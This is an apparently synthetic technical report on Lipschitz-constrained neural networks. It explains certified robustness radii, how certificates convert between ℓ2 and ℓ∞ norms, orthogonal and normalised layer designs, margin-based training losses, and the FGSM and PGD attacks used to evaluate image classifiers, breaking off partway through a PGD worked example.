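# Testing Lipschitz-Constrained Neural Networks with Gradient-Based Attacks

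## Lipschitz bounds, adversarial perturbations and the two measures of robustness

A Lipschitz-constrained neural network is a classifier whose outputs can change only at a limited rate as its input changes. Researchers build such networks because a change to a photograph too faint for a person to notice can switch the class an ordinary image classifier predicts. Given the limit on the rate, a short calculation proves that no change below a certain size can switch the prediction. Researchers also attack these networks by following the gradient of a loss function to search for a change that switches the prediction, and they count the images for which the search fails. The proof and the attack give two measures of robustness, which are often far apart for the same network.

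### Classifiers, perturbations and attackers

A classifier takes an input x, a list of d numbers, and returns one score for each class. In CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, d is 3,072 because each image has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each. The scores are called logits, and the predicted class is the one with the highest logit. Most networks then convert the logits into probabilities with the softmax function. Softmax keeps the scores in the same order, so a proof about the prediction only needs to cover the network up to the logits, as Tsuzuku, Sato and Sugiyama (2018) observe in *Lipschitz-Margin Training*.

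*Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training* (Khan, Gehring and Paaßen, 2026) defines an adversarial perturbation as an imperceptible change to the input that flips the model's prediction. "Imperceptible" has no exact numerical definition, so evaluations instead allow the attacker to add any perturbation δ whose size is at most a chosen number ε, the perturbation budget.

A norm is a rule for measuring the size of a list of numbers, and two norms matter here. The ℓ2 norm is Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest absolute entry, however many other entries change. Suppose an attacker brightens every colour value of a CIFAR-10 image by 1/255, one step on the usual scale of 256 levels. The change has size 1/255 in ℓ∞ and about 55/255 in ℓ2. If the attacker instead raises a single colour value by 55/255, the size is 55/255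 in both norms. A limit on the size of a perturbation is therefore meaningful only if the norm is specified.

NIST (2025), the US standards institute, defines a white-box attack as one by an attacker with full knowledge of the system, including its architecture and training data. NIST acknowledges that this assumption is very strong but justifies it as a way to test systems against worst-case adversaries. A black-box attacker knows little or nothing about the system and can at most send it inputs and read the outputs. The attacks in this report are white-box because they compute gradients through the network. A proof of robustness holds against both kinds of attacker.

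### The Lipschitz constant

Let f(x) be the vector of logits. The function f is L-Lipschitz in the ℓ2 norm if, for every pair of inputs x and x′,

‖f(x) − f(x′)‖₂ ≤ L · ‖x − x′‖₂.

The smallest L that satisfies this is the Lipschitz constant. With L = 2, moving the input by 0.1 moves the logit vector by at most 0.2. For a differentiable function with a single output, L is the maximum length of its gradient over the whole input space, a standard result set out in *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan, 2026). A steep region therefore raises the constant used for every real photograph, even if that region is far from all of them.

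The definition applies to the logits and cannot apply to the predicted class. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026), a tutorial on these networks, explains that the class jumps at a decision boundary, whereas a Lipschitz function is always continuous. "A Lipschitz classifier" is shorthand for a classifier with Lipschitz logits.

Computing a neural network's exact Lipschitz constant is NP-hard, so in practice engineers work with an upper bound, usually the product of the layers' constants. An upper bound is enough for a proof, though if it is too high, the proof covers a smaller distance than it could. An estimate that is too low invalidates the proof. Khan and colleagues train their network by sampling random noise around the training images and penalising the network wherever it breaks the desired bound. This encourages a small constant but does not prove a bound on it,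 so they describe the robustness they measure as empirical.

A small Lipschitz constant does not by itself make a classifier useful. A function that returns the same logits for every input has L = 0, but it cannot distinguish between classes.

### From the constant to a certified radius

The certificate combines L with the margin M, the true class's logit minus the highest logit among the other classes. Suppose the network classifies x correctly, so that M is positive, and an attacker adds δ to x. The argument below shows how large δ must be before another class can overtake the true one. It follows Tsuzuku and colleagues, with the algebra written out a little differently.

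1. By the Lipschitz property, the logit vector moves by at most r = L · ‖δ‖₂.
2. Pick any rival class. Let a be the change in the true class's logit and b the change in the rival's. These are two entries of the whole movement, so a² + b² ≤ r².
3. The true class's lead over the rival shrinks by b − a. Since (b − a)² = 2(a² + b²) − (a + b)², and the last term cannot help the attacker, (b − a)² ≤ 2r². The lead therefore shrinks by at most √2 · r.
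4. The lead started at M or more. After the perturbation it is still at least M − √2 · L · ‖δ‖₂, which is positive as long as ‖δ‖₂ < M / (√2 · L).

The rival in step 2 was arbitrary, so the conclusion covers all of them at once. The certified radius is

R = M / (√2 · L).

The factor of √2 comes from step 3. Either logit could move by r on its own, but the ℓ2 norm of their combined change is at most r, so if the true logit falls by r, the rival's cannot rise at all. The attacker does best by lowering the true logit by r/√2 and raising the rival's by r/√2, which narrows the gap between them by √2 · r rather than 2r.

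The factor depends on the norm. *Preventing Gradient Attenuation in Lipschitz Constrained Convolutional Networks* (Li, Haque and colleagues, 2019) proves a general version for the ℓp norms, in which the factor is 2^((p−1)/p). This is √2 at p = 2 and approaches 2 as p grows towards infinity, because in ℓ∞ both logits can move by the full amount. The constant L must be measured in the same norm.

For example, suppose a network with L = 2 gives a picture of a cat the logits 4 for cat, 2 for dog and −1 for ship. The margin is 4 − 2 = 2, so the certified radius is 2 / (1.414 × 2), or about 0.707. A perturbation of length 0.5 can move the logit vector by at most 1. In the worst case, the cat logit falls to about 3.29 and the dog logit rises to about 2.71, so cat still has the highest logit. At the certified radius, the logit vector can move by about 1.414, which is just enough to bring both logits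 to 3.

No proof that uses only L can replace √2 with a smaller constant. A remark in *Rethinking Lipschitz Neural Networks and Certified Robustness* (2022) describes a Lipschitz function for which every inequality in the argument is an equality, as in the tie between cat and dog above, so its prediction is lost at the certified radius.

Using more knowledge about the network can give a larger certified radius. Tsuzuku and colleagues give a second certificate for networks that end in an ordinary linear layer, where each class has its own weight vector. It multiplies the Lipschitz constant of everything before that layer by the distance between the weight vectors of the true class and the rival. This helps because the difference between two classes' scores cannot change quickly when their weight vectors are similar. The certificate is never worse than the √2 formula if that formula uses the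 same constant for the earlier layers and the exact constant of the last one. Tsuzuku and colleagues used this second certificate in their experiments.

### Why a large margin proves nothing by itself

M is easier to read than L because it comes with every prediction. But a confident network, one whose true class leads by a wide margin, is not necessarily robust, because the formula also depends on L.

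The simplest objection is that rescaling the logits changes the Lipschitz constant but not the certified radius. In the cat example, multiplying all the logits by 10 raises both the margin and the Lipschitz constant from 2 to 20, so the certified radius stays at 0.707. No prediction changes, on this picture or any other. In *LiST*, Chiron, Mamalet and colleagues (2026) make the same point about temperature scaling, a common way of adjusting a network's confidence by dividing its logits by a constant. It can correct the confidence but cannot alter the certified radius.

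Brau and colleagues plotted how the margins of two real networks change on a flat slice of the input space around one CIFAR-10 image. One axis of the slice was the direction in which the margin falls fastest, and the other was a random direction perpendicular to it. The networks were an unconstrained ResNet-56, which is a common image network, and a network whose layers keep L at or below 1 by construction.

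| | ResNet-56, no constraint | 1-Lipschitz network |
|---|---|---|
| Margin at the image | 10.2 | about 0.34 (implied by the radius) |
| ℓ2 distance | margin gone within about 0.07 | prediction certified out to about 0.24 |

The ResNet-56's margin was about thirty times larger than the constrained network's, but it fell to zero in less than a third of the distance. The actual gap between the two distances may be larger, because 0.07 is the distance to an error that Brau and colleagues found on one slice, and a nearer one may exist off the slice. The constrained network's nearest error is guaranteed to be at least 0.24 away in every direction.

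These figures also give a lower bound on the ResNet's Lipschitz constant L. A margin can fall by at most √2 · L per unit of distance. This one fell by 10.2 within 0.07, so L must be at least 10.2 / (1.414 × 0.07), or roughly 100. Wrongly assuming L = 1 would give a certified radius of 10.2 / 1.414 ≈ 7.2, about a hundred times the distance at which the prediction changes. One image and one pair of networks are enough for a counterexample, but they don't show how often ordinary networks behave this way.

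An unconstrained network built from standard layers also has a Lipschitz constant (the attention layers of transformers are an exception). A computed bound on that constant gives valid certificates for the network's predictions, but the certified radii tend to be tiny. For a small network with ordinary training on 28 × 28 images, Tsuzuku and colleagues certified a median ℓ2 radius of 0.012. After training the same architecture with a loss that rewards a large margin relative to the bound, they certified a median of 1.02.

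### Certified, true and attacked accuracy

A certificate shows that a prediction is stable, not that it is correct. The true label is unavailable when a network is in use, so the formula uses the top class's lead over the runner-up, whether or not the top class is correct. If the network confidently classifies a cat as a dog, the certificate guarantees only that it will classify every nearby image as a dog too. Brau and colleagues remark that certifying correctness would require the ground truth at prediction time, which no current method comes close to supplying. Test sets include the true labels, so evaluations measure correctness and stability together.

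Fix a network, a test set, a norm and a budget ε. Three quantities follow.

True robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that the network classifies correctly under every perturbation within the budget, including no perturbation at all. Computing it exactly requires finding the distance from each input to its nearest error, which Chiron and colleagues note is NP-hard.

Certified accuracy is the share of test inputs that the network classifies correctly with a certified radius of at least ε. Computing it takes one run of the network per input. With L = 1 and an ℓ2 budget of 36/255, or about 0.14, an image counts towards certified accuracy if the network's score for the true class is at least 0.20 higher than its score for any other class.

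Attacked accuracy is the share of test inputs that the network still classifies correctly after a particular attack applies the strongest perturbation it finds within the budget. It can be measured with FGSM and PGD, the best-known gradient-based attacks.

The three always stand in the same order:

certified accuracy ≤ true robust accuracy ≤ attacked accuracy.

If an input has a valid certificate at ε, no harmful perturbation exists within ε, so the input also counts towards true robust accuracy. Every input that counts towards true robust accuracy also counts towards attacked accuracy, because an attack can't find a perturbation that doesn't exist. Neither implication holds in reverse, because an input without a certificate may still be robust, and a stronger attack may find a harmful perturbation that a weaker one missed.

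Suppose a network classifies 800 of 1,000 test images correctly, certifies 450 of those at ε, and misclassifies 200 of the 800 under attack. Its certified accuracy is 45% and its attacked accuracy is 60%, so its true robust accuracy is between the two. The remaining 150 images survived the attack but have no certificate, and these measurements don't show how many of them have an adversarial perturbation within ε that the attack missed.

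The ordering also explains why neither number can replace the other. A network may be hard to fool but have no usable bound on L, in which case its certified accuracy is near zero and is a poor measure of its real robustness. A high attacked accuracy may just as easily result from a weak attack as from a robust network. The gap between the two numbers measures the evaluator's uncertainty about the network's real robustness.

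All of this assumes that both measurements use the same network, inputs, norm and budget, that L is an upper bound, and that the attack stays within ε. Certified accuracy at one budget and attacked accuracy at another are bounds on different quantities. Evaluators most easily overlook the norm, since budgets in different norms can look alike.

### Converting between norms

Many certificates for Lipschitz-constrained networks cover perturbations of bounded ℓ2 norm, while FGSM and the usual form of PGD bound the ℓ∞ norm. Comparing them requires working out which ℓ∞ perturbations an ℓ2 certificate covers.

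If no entry of δ exceeds r in size, the squares of its d entries sum to at most d · r², so its ℓ2 length is at most √d · r. An ℓ2 certificate of radius R covers all such perturbations when √d · r ≤ R, so it guarantees an ℓ∞ radius of R/√d. The ℓ2 certificate alone cannot guarantee more, because a perturbation that changes every entry by the same amount r has a length of exactly √d · r. Conversely, an ℓ∞ radius of r guarantees an ℓ2 radius of r, because no entry of a perturbation exceeds its ℓ2 length in size.

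For CIFAR-10, √3,072 is about 55.4, so an ℓ2 radius of 36/255 guarantees an ℓ∞ radius of only about 0.65/255. This is less than one step on the 256-level scale, so the ℓ∞ guarantee covers no changes to images stored at that precision, where any change alters some value by at least a full step. The ℓ2 guarantee still covers many changes, including every way of changing 1,296 of the 3,072 values by one step each, because √1,296 is 36.

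*Boosting the Certified Robustness of L-infinity Distance Nets* (2021) gives the ℓ2 radius a method must certify on CIFAR-10 to cover the usual ℓ∞ budgets. A budget of 2/255 requires a radius of 0.4347, about three times 36/255. A budget of 8/255 requires 1.739, more than twelve times 36/255.

The figure of 36/255 has caused some confusion on this point. *Scaling provable adversarial defenses* (2018) chose it as the radius at which an ℓ2 ball has approximately the same volume as an ℓ∞ ball of radius 2/255. Despite the similar volumes, the ℓ2 ball does not contain the ℓ∞ ball, which in 3,072 dimensions is a cube with corners at an ℓ2 distance of about 111/255 from its centre. The paper's conversion is also rough. Its printed formula, √(d/π) · ε, gives 36/255 for d = 1,024, the number of pixels in an image, but about 62.5/255 for d = 3,072, the number of colour values.

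Converted guarantees are weak in practice as well. The median ℓ2 radius of 1.02 that Tsuzuku and colleagues certified on 28 × 28 images converts to an ℓ∞ radius of 0.036. They acknowledge that an earlier method, working directly in ℓ∞ on the same network, had certified more than 94% of examples against perturbations of up to 0.1, though it required much more computation.

If an ℓ∞ attack with a budget of 8/255 fools a network on an image that has an ℓ2 certificate of 36/255, the attack does not refute the certificate. The certificate covers only perturbations of ℓ2 length up to 36/255, while the attack can use perturbations of ℓ2 length up to about 443/255.

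## How networks are made Lipschitz, and which methods give a guarantee

A useful certificate needs an upper bound on L that is close to the true constant. Engineers get one by controlling each layer separately, because a single layer is simple enough to analyse.

### From one layer to the whole network

A typical network alternates linear layers, which multiply their input by a weight matrix W and add a fixed vector, with simple non-linear functions called activations. Suppose the first layer has Lipschitz constant L₁ and the second L₂. Moving the input by a distance r moves the first layer's output by at most L₁ · r, and that movement changes the second layer's output by at most L₂ · L₁ · r. Continuing through K layers gives

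L ≤ L₁ · L₂ · … · L_K.

A layer is 1-Lipschitz if its Lipschitz constant is at most 1, and a stack of 1-Lipschitz layers is a 1-Lipschitz network at any depth. Cisse, Bojanowski and colleagues (2017) point out in *Parseval Networks* that the bound on the network's constant can otherwise grow exponentially with depth. For example, twenty layers with a constant of 1.5 each give a bound of more than 3,000.

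The singular values of a weight matrix are the factors by which it stretches vectors along a set of perpendicular directions. The largest singular value, called the spectral norm, is the Lipschitz constant of the linear layer. The most common activation, ReLU, replaces negative numbers with zero and is 1-Lipschitz.

The product of the layers' Lipschitz constants can be far higher than the network's true constant. Suppose one layer doubles the first coordinate and halves the second, and the next layer does the reverse. Each has a constant of 2, so the product is 4, but together they leave every input unchanged and the true constant is 1. A certificate based on the product would cover only a quarter of the distance that the true constant allows. In *Almost-Orthogonal Layers for Efficient General-Purpose Lipschitz Networks*, Prach and Lampert (2022) say the product is generally a loose bound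 because each layer stretches most in one particular direction, and these directions rarely line up from layer to layer.

The constraint has to act during training, so that the optimiser searches for weights that both fit the data and satisfy the constraint. Dividing a finished network's weights by their spectral norms does not help, because the margins shrink along with the Lipschitz bound.

### Spectral normalisation

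The most direct constraint replaces the weight matrix W with W / ‖W‖₂, where ‖W‖₂ is the spectral norm, every time the network runs. Computing the norm exactly takes a lot of computation for large layers, so implementations estimate it with the power method. This method starts with a random vector and repeatedly multiplies it by W and its transpose Wᵀ, rescaling it each time, which turns the vector towards the direction that W stretches most. The estimate approaches the true norm from below, so stopping early gives a value that is too low.

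Prach and Lampert use a formula instead of the iteration. Their layer, AOL, takes any matrix P and divides its i-th column by the square root of the i-th row sum of |PᵀP|, which is PᵀP with each entry replaced by its absolute value. They prove that the resulting matrix has a spectral norm of at most 1. The formula overestimates how much most matrices stretch their inputs, but it is exact when the columns of P are perpendicular. Training therefore favours nearly perpendicular columns, which let the network produce a wider range of outputs.

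### Gradient attenuation

Spectral normalisation limits only the largest singular value, and the others may be much smaller. A layer can therefore shorten the gradient of the loss as it passes backwards during training, and no 1-Lipschitz layer can lengthen it again. Li and colleagues call this shortening gradient norm attenuation. If each of twenty layers keeps 90% of the gradient's length, only 12% is left at the input. The network's actual slope is then about 0.12, but the certificate is still calculated with a slope of 1, so the certified radius is roughly an eighth of what the true slope would justify.

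The remedy is gradient norm preservation, in which every layer leaves the gradient's length unchanged. A square linear layer does this only if its weight matrix W is orthogonal, meaning WᵀW = I, where I is the identity matrix. All the singular values of such a matrix are 1, so it rotates or reflects vectors without changing their length.

The activation must also preserve the gradient's length, and ReLU does not, because its gradient is zero wherever its input is negative. Anil, Lucas and Grosse (2019), in *Sorting Out Lipschitz Function Approximation*, consider networks with one output, weight matrices of spectral norm at most 1, and a 1-Lipschitz activation that acts on each number separately and never decreases. They prove that if such a network has a gradient of length 1 almost everywhere, it is a linear function. These networks therefore cannot compute even the absolute value |x|, whose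 gradient has length 1 everywhere except at 0.

GroupSort, a replacement for ReLU, divides the numbers in a layer into groups and sorts each group. With groups of two, it is called MaxMin and turns (3, −1, −2, 5) into (−1, 3, −2, 5), whereas ReLU would return (3, 0, 0, 5). Sorting only rearranges the numbers, so the gradient keeps its norm as it passes back through the activation. A MaxMin network can also compute |x| using two weight matrices with norms no greater than 1. The first layer turns x into x/√2 and −x/√2, MaxMin sorts them, and the last layer subtracts the smaller from the larger and divides by √2.

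Attenuation may be less of a problem in practice than this theory suggests. In *1-Lipschitz Layers Compared*, Prach, Brau and colleagues trained seven kinds of 1-Lipschitz layer under equal conditions and found no evidence of vanishing gradients in the three that may shrink their input. This is probably because such layers end up nearly orthogonal after training, as Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) report in *LipNeXt*. All the networks in the comparison used MaxMin, so the results are not evidence that ReLU networks avoid attenuation.

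### Penalties that push weights towards orthogonality

Parseval networks, which Cisse and colleagues introduced, add a penalty for each weight matrix:

R(W) = (β/2) · ‖WᵀW − I‖².

The penalty is zero when W is orthogonal, and β sets its strength. Minimising it fully after every training step would be too slow, so Cisse and colleagues take a single approximate step:

W ← (1 + β)W − βWWᵀW.

This changes each singular value s to (1 + β)s − βs³, which moves it towards 1. With β = 0.01, a singular value of 1.2 becomes about 1.195. The next training step may push it up again, so the finished weights are only approximately orthogonal. Small excesses compound over many layers. If twenty layers each have a constant of 1.05, the product is 2.65, and a certificate that assumed L = 1 would give radii 2.65 times larger than the product supports.

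An evaluator can still certify a Parseval network by computing an upper bound on each layer's norm after training. The penalty makes that bound smaller but does not guarantee any bound by itself.

### Exactly orthogonal layers

Other methods build the constraint into a formula. The optimiser adjusts free parameters, and the formula converts them into an orthogonal matrix whatever their values. The Block Reflector Orthogonal layer, or BRO, by Lai, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss*, uses

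W = I − 2V(VᵀV)⁻¹Vᵀ,

where V is a free matrix with fewer columns than rows, none of them a combination of the others. The product P = V(VᵀV)⁻¹Vᵀ projects a vector onto the space that the columns of V span. Projecting twice is the same as projecting once, so PP = P and

WᵀW = (I − 2P)(I − 2P) = I − 4P + 4P = I.

If V is the single column (1, 1), the layer sends (3, 4) to (−4, −3), and both have length 5. One BRO layer can produce only reflections of this kind, so it cannot represent every orthogonal matrix. Lai and colleagues still found deep networks of BRO layers competitive with the alternatives. The Cayley layer uses another exact formula, W = (I − A)(I + A)⁻¹, where A is a matrix that changes sign when transposed.

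Convolutional layers, the standard layers for images, are harder to make orthogonal. They apply one small array of weights, the kernel, at every position of the image. The patches it covers at neighbouring positions share pixels, so making the kernel orthogonal as a matrix does not make the whole layer orthogonal. Cayley and BRO layers instead use a Fourier transform to turn the convolution into a separate matrix multiplication for each frequency, and make each of those matrices orthogonal.

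BCOP, introduced by Li and colleagues, instead builds the kernel from small orthogonal pieces. They also found that the set of orthogonal convolutions consists of disconnected parts, which hinders training because gradient descent cannot move between them. For one-dimensional convolutions with a kernel of size 3 and 64 channels, their formula gives 258 parts. Doubling the number of channels lets a single part represent every convolution BCOP could represent before, but it also quadruples the number of parameters.

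Some layers described as orthogonal would be exactly orthogonal only if an infinite calculation were completed. SOC truncates an infinite series to 5 terms in training and 12 afterwards, and LOT runs a fixed number of steps of Newton's method. Lai and colleagues warn that either approximation can break the 1-Lipschitz bound. They found that LOT lost orthogonality on badly conditioned parameters even in 64-bit arithmetic, and that a common choice of starting weights was enough to cause this loss.

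Stopping an iterative calculation early does not break a Lipschitz guarantee if the error can only make the Lipschitz constant too small. BCOP relies on an iteration by Björck and Bowie, whose simplest version changes each singular value s to 1.5s − 0.5s³. A singular value of 0.5 becomes 0.69, then 0.87, then 0.98, approaching 1 without passing it. If every singular value starts at 1 or below, stopping early therefore leaves a matrix that is not quite orthogonal but is still 1-Lipschitz.

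### Residual layers

A residual layer adds its input x to its calculated result g(x), which makes deep networks easier to train. The Lipschitz bounds of the two terms also add, so if g is 1-Lipschitz, the layer's bound is 2. Bounds multiply across layers, so twenty such layers have a bound of 2^20, or about a million.

The convex potential layer, CPL, avoids this by subtracting a matched term:

x − (2 / ‖W‖₂²) · Wᵀσ(Wx + b),

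where σ is usually ReLU and b is a fixed vector. In one dimension, with W = 1 and b = 0, positive inputs give x − 2x = −x and negative inputs give x. The slope is 1 or −1 everywhere, so the layer is non-linear without exceeding a constant of 1. CPL needs the spectral norm, which implementations estimate with the power method. SLL, the SDP-based Lipschitz layer, keeps the same structure but replaces the norm with a closed-form bound like AOL's, so its guarantee does not depend on an estimate.

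Prach and colleagues compared the methods by giving each one 24 hours on one graphics processor. On CIFAR-10, at an ℓ2 budget of 36/255, the best certified accuracies ranged from 61.1% for Cayley to 66.3% for SOC, whose bound depends on a truncated series. CPL reached 65.2% and SLL reached 62.8%. Layers with a built-in residual connection, including SOC, generally did better.

### Optimisation on the orthogonal manifold

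The orthogonal matrices form a curved surface, or manifold, within the space of all matrices. An ordinary training step moves in a straight line and leaves the surface. LipNeXt, the architecture of Hu and colleagues, starts with orthogonal weight matrices and updates each one by multiplying it by exp(A), where A changes sign when transposed. For such an A, exp(A) is exactly orthogonal, so the updated matrix stays on the surface.

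Computing exp(A) in full at every step is too slow, so LipNeXt uses I + A + A²/2 when A is small and adds more terms for larger steps. The three-term approximation slightly stretches some directions. At the largest A for which LipNeXt uses it, the stretch is at most about one part in five million per step, but the approximation never shrinks any direction, so the stretching accumulates. Hu and colleagues therefore reset all the singular values to 1 after each pass through the training data. Rounding is a separate concern because they train in bfloat16, which keeps only two or three significant digits. Brau and colleagues caution that the validity of the Lipschitz constant then depends on the arithmetic of the whole pipeline.

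No one has found a comparable update for convolution kernels. Hu and colleagues prove that, for a single channel with wrap-around edges, a convolution preserves length only if it shifts the image, possibly flipping its sign. LipNeXt therefore uses no convolutions. It shifts some channels by one pixel and mixes the channels with orthogonal matrices, which takes little enough computation to allow networks of one to two billion parameters. The largest network reached 41.2% certified accuracy at 36/255 on ImageNet, a much larger image collection than CIFAR-10.

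### Three kinds of bound

What an evaluator may claim depends on how they obtained L, which the name of the training method does not always settle.

| Bound on L | Typical origin | What an evaluator may claim |
|---|---|---|
| Proven for all inputs | An exact layer formula (Cayley, BRO, AOL, SLL), or an upper bound computed from the finished weights | Certified accuracy, a lower bound on true robust accuracy |
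| Estimated | A power method stopped early, a truncated series without an error bound, a search for the steepest gradient | A radius that holds if the estimate is high enough, reported with the method and number of iterations |
| Encouraged at sampled points | A penalty on the network's slope at or near training inputs | Attacked accuracy only |

An estimated Lipschitz constant can look like a proven one because both go into the same formula. Luo and colleagues describe a numerical method that searches for the input with the largest gradient norm. Every norm it finds is a lower bound on L, so the search can refute a claimed constant but cannot prove one. Prach and Lampert say the margin training of Tsuzuku and colleagues lacks a formal guarantee because it relies on numerical estimates of the singular values. This caveat applies to the median radii of 0.012 and 1.02 in the previous section.

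A penalty at sampled points gives the weakest support for a guarantee. Anil and colleagues note that penalties on a network's gradients constrain it only locally, and a function can be flat at every training image and steep between them. The prototype classifier of Khan and colleagues uses a noise-based penalty of this kind. Parseval networks instead use a penalty on the weights, from which an evaluator can later compute a bound for all inputs.

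### A training loss with an offset and a temperature

A proven Lipschitz constant of 1 does not produce large margins by itself, so Prach and Lampert train with a modified version of cross-entropy, the standard loss for classifiers. They subtract an offset u from the true class's logit, divide all the logits by a temperature t, apply softmax and cross-entropy, and multiply the result by t.

The offset u sets a target for the margin M, because the true class leads after the subtraction only if M exceeds u. With u = √2, an image with a margin of 1 is correctly classified, but its true class trails by 0.41 after the subtraction, so the loss is still high. For a 1-Lipschitz network, a margin of √2 corresponds to a certified radius of 1. More generally, the offset for a target radius ε is u = √2 · L · ε. Prach and colleagues used twice that value to allow for smaller margins on new images.

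The temperature controls how sharply the pressure falls off around the target. If only one rival class matters, the loss pushes the margin upwards with strength

1 / (1 + exp((M − u)/t)).

With u = √2 and t = 1/4, the strength is 0.97 at a margin of 0.5, 0.5 at the target, and 0.002 at a margin of 3. With t = 1, it is 0.71, 0.5, and 0.17 at the same margins, so training keeps enlarging margins that are already big enough.

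Standard cross-entropy has u = 0 and t = 1, which suits 1-Lipschitz networks badly because their margins are small. At a margin of 0.34, as in the earlier example from Brau and colleagues, the strength is 0.42, and for an image misclassified by the same amount it is only 0.58, so errors get little priority. In *Pay attention to your loss*, Béthune, Boissin and colleagues partly blame this default temperature for the reputation of 1-Lipschitz networks as inaccurate. After tuning the loss, they reached 88.2% accuracy on CIFAR-10 with a small 1-Lipschitz network. They also show that, for a loss without an offset, training approaches the highest possible accuracy on the training data as t approaches zero, and maximises the average margin, counting errors as negative, as t grows. They construct cases in which the classifier that maximises the average margin is wrong almost half the time even though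 the classes do not overlap.

This temperature acts during training, so unlike temperature scaling of a finished network it can change the certified radii.

Prach and Lampert trained one small AOL network on CIFAR-10 with five settings. The second column gives the radius, calculated from the offset, at which a 1-Lipschitz network meets the target.

| Offset u, temperature t | Target radius | Accuracy, no perturbation | Certified at 36/255 | Certified at 108/255 | Certified at 1 |
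|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| √2/16, 1/64 | 1/16 | 79.8% | 45.3% | 3.3% | 0.0% |
| √2/4, 1/16 | 1/4 | 77.4% | 63.0% | 33.0% | 2.5% |
| √2, 1/4 | 1 | 70.4% | 62.6% | 47.9% | 22.2% |
| 4√2, 1 | 4 | 59.8% | 55.5% | 46.5% | 30.8% |
| 16√2, 4 | 16 | 48.2% | 45.2% | 39.4% | 28.6% |

Every increase in the target lowered ordinary accuracy, and the best setting depended on the perturbation budget. The fifth setting was worse than the fourth in every column, so a target can be too high even for large perturbations. Prach and Lampert changed u and t in proportion, so the table does not separate the effects of u and t.

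Lai and colleagues argue that a Lipschitz network has too little capacity to give every image a large margin. Their logit annealing loss keeps the offset and temperature but adds a factor that shrinks the loss on images whose margins are already large. This leaves more capacity for the other images. On CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 classes, the median certified radius was 0.284 with logit annealing, compared with 0.258 with cross-entropy. A loss that rewards larger margins without limit reached 0.275, and the radii varied more between images.

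## How FGSM, PGD and stronger attacks search for an error

An attack does not need the Lipschitz constant. It uses the gradient of a loss with respect to the input, which gives the rate at which the loss changes with each pixel value. Backpropagation, which computes gradients during training, also computes this one. The attacker looks for a perturbation δ within the budget ε that maximizes the loss, because a high loss usually means a wrong prediction. Cross-entropy is the most common attack loss, although attacks that use other losses often find more errors.

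### One step: FGSM

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, proposed the fast gradient sign method, or FGSM. Let g be the gradient of the loss at the image x. The attacker adds

δ = ε · sign(g),

which raises a pixel value by ε where the gradient is positive and lowers it by ε where the gradient is negative. If the loss were linear, no other perturbation within the ℓ∞ budget would raise it further, because every pixel moves as far as it may in the direction that helps. For an ℓ2 budget, the best step on a linear loss follows the gradient itself:

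δ = ε · g / ‖g‖₂.

*Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision*, a 2018 survey, lists this version as the Fast Gradient L2 method.

The attacker then clips the perturbed image to the valid pixel range, here 0 to 1. Clipping only moves a value back towards the original, so the image stays within the budget, but part of the budget goes unused.

### A linear classifier, where one step is enough

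A classifier for 28 × 28 greyscale images, such as the handwritten digits in MNIST, could multiply each of the 784 pixel values by 1/28, add up the results and add a constant. The sign of this score determines which of two classes the classifier picks. An image might have a score of 0.7.

The weights have an ℓ2 length of √784/28 = 1, so a perturbation of length r can lower the score by at most r. The decision boundary is therefore at an ℓ2 distance of 0.7. (The factor of √2 doesn't apply because there is only one score.) Under an ℓ∞ budget of r, the attacker can lower all 784 values by r, which lowers the score by 784 · r/28 = 28r. The boundary is therefore at an ℓ∞ distance of 0.7/28 = 0.025, or a little over six steps on the 256-level scale.

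Croce and Hein (2020), in *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack*, give the general rule that the distance to a linear boundary is the gap between the scores divided by a norm of the gap's gradient. The norm is the ℓ2 norm for ℓ2 perturbations. For ℓ∞ perturbations, it is the sum of the absolute values of the gradient's entries, which is 28 in this example.

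Every entry of the gradient has the same sign, so a single FGSM step with ε = 0.025 lowers every pixel by 0.025 and brings the score to exactly zero, the decision boundary. Any larger ε changes the prediction. The ℓ2 step of length 0.7 is the same perturbation, because 0.025 × √784 = 0.7.

The direction in which each pixel is changed matters far more than the size of the change. If the attacker moved each pixel up or down by 0.025 at random, the effects on the score would mostly cancel out, and the score would typically move by about 0.025 instead of 0.7. Goodfellow and colleagues tested FGSM on a linear model that tells handwritten 3s from 7s. For a linear model, FGSM finds the worst perturbation within the ℓ∞ budget. At ε = 0.25, it raised the model's error rate from 1.6% to 99%.

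Limits on pixel values can increase the distance an attack must cover to reach the decision boundary. If half the pixels in the example are already black, the attacker cannot lower them, and FGSM with ε = 0.025 only reduces the score to 0.35. To reach the boundary, the other 392 pixels would have to fall by 0.05 each, which doubles the ℓ∞ distance and raises the ℓ2 distance to about 0.99.

### Many steps: PGD

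The gradient at x describes a neural network only close to x. In *Rethinking Empirical Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness Using First-Order Attack Methods*, Lee and Chandrakasan (2020) applied FGSM with ε = 8/255 to a small CIFAR-10 network. The step switched 7.73% of the ReLU units on or off. It also changed which inputs max pooling selected, affecting 20.60% of the max-pooling units. After so many changes, the gradient used to choose the step no longer describes the network accurately. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reports that networks are markedly less linear along the FGSM direction than along a random one.

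Projected gradient descent (PGD) recomputes the gradient at each step. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) established the standard form of the attack.

1. Start at a random point within the budget around x. Some versions start at x itself.
2. Compute the gradient g of the loss at the current point.
3. Move by α · sign(g) for an ℓ∞ budget, or by α · g/‖g‖₂ for an ℓ2 budget, where α is the step size.
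4. Project back into the budget. For ℓ∞, clip every entry of δ to between −ε and ε. For ℓ2, if δ is longer than ε, shrink it to length ε without changing its direction.
5. Clip the pixel values to between 0 and 1.
6. Repeat steps 2 to 5 a set number of times.

A small example shows what the extra steps achieve. Let a and b be the changes to two inputs, with an ℓ2 budget of 0.5, and let the score be 0.8 − a − 4ab. A negative score again means an error. At the start, where a = b = 0, changing b alone has no effect on the score, so the gradient's b component is zero.

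| Attack | Point (a, b) | Score |
|---|---|---|
| One step of 0.5 | (0.50, 0) | 0.30 |
| PGD, first step of 0.25 | (0.25, 0) | 0.55 |
| PGD, second step | (0.43, 0.18) | 0.07 |
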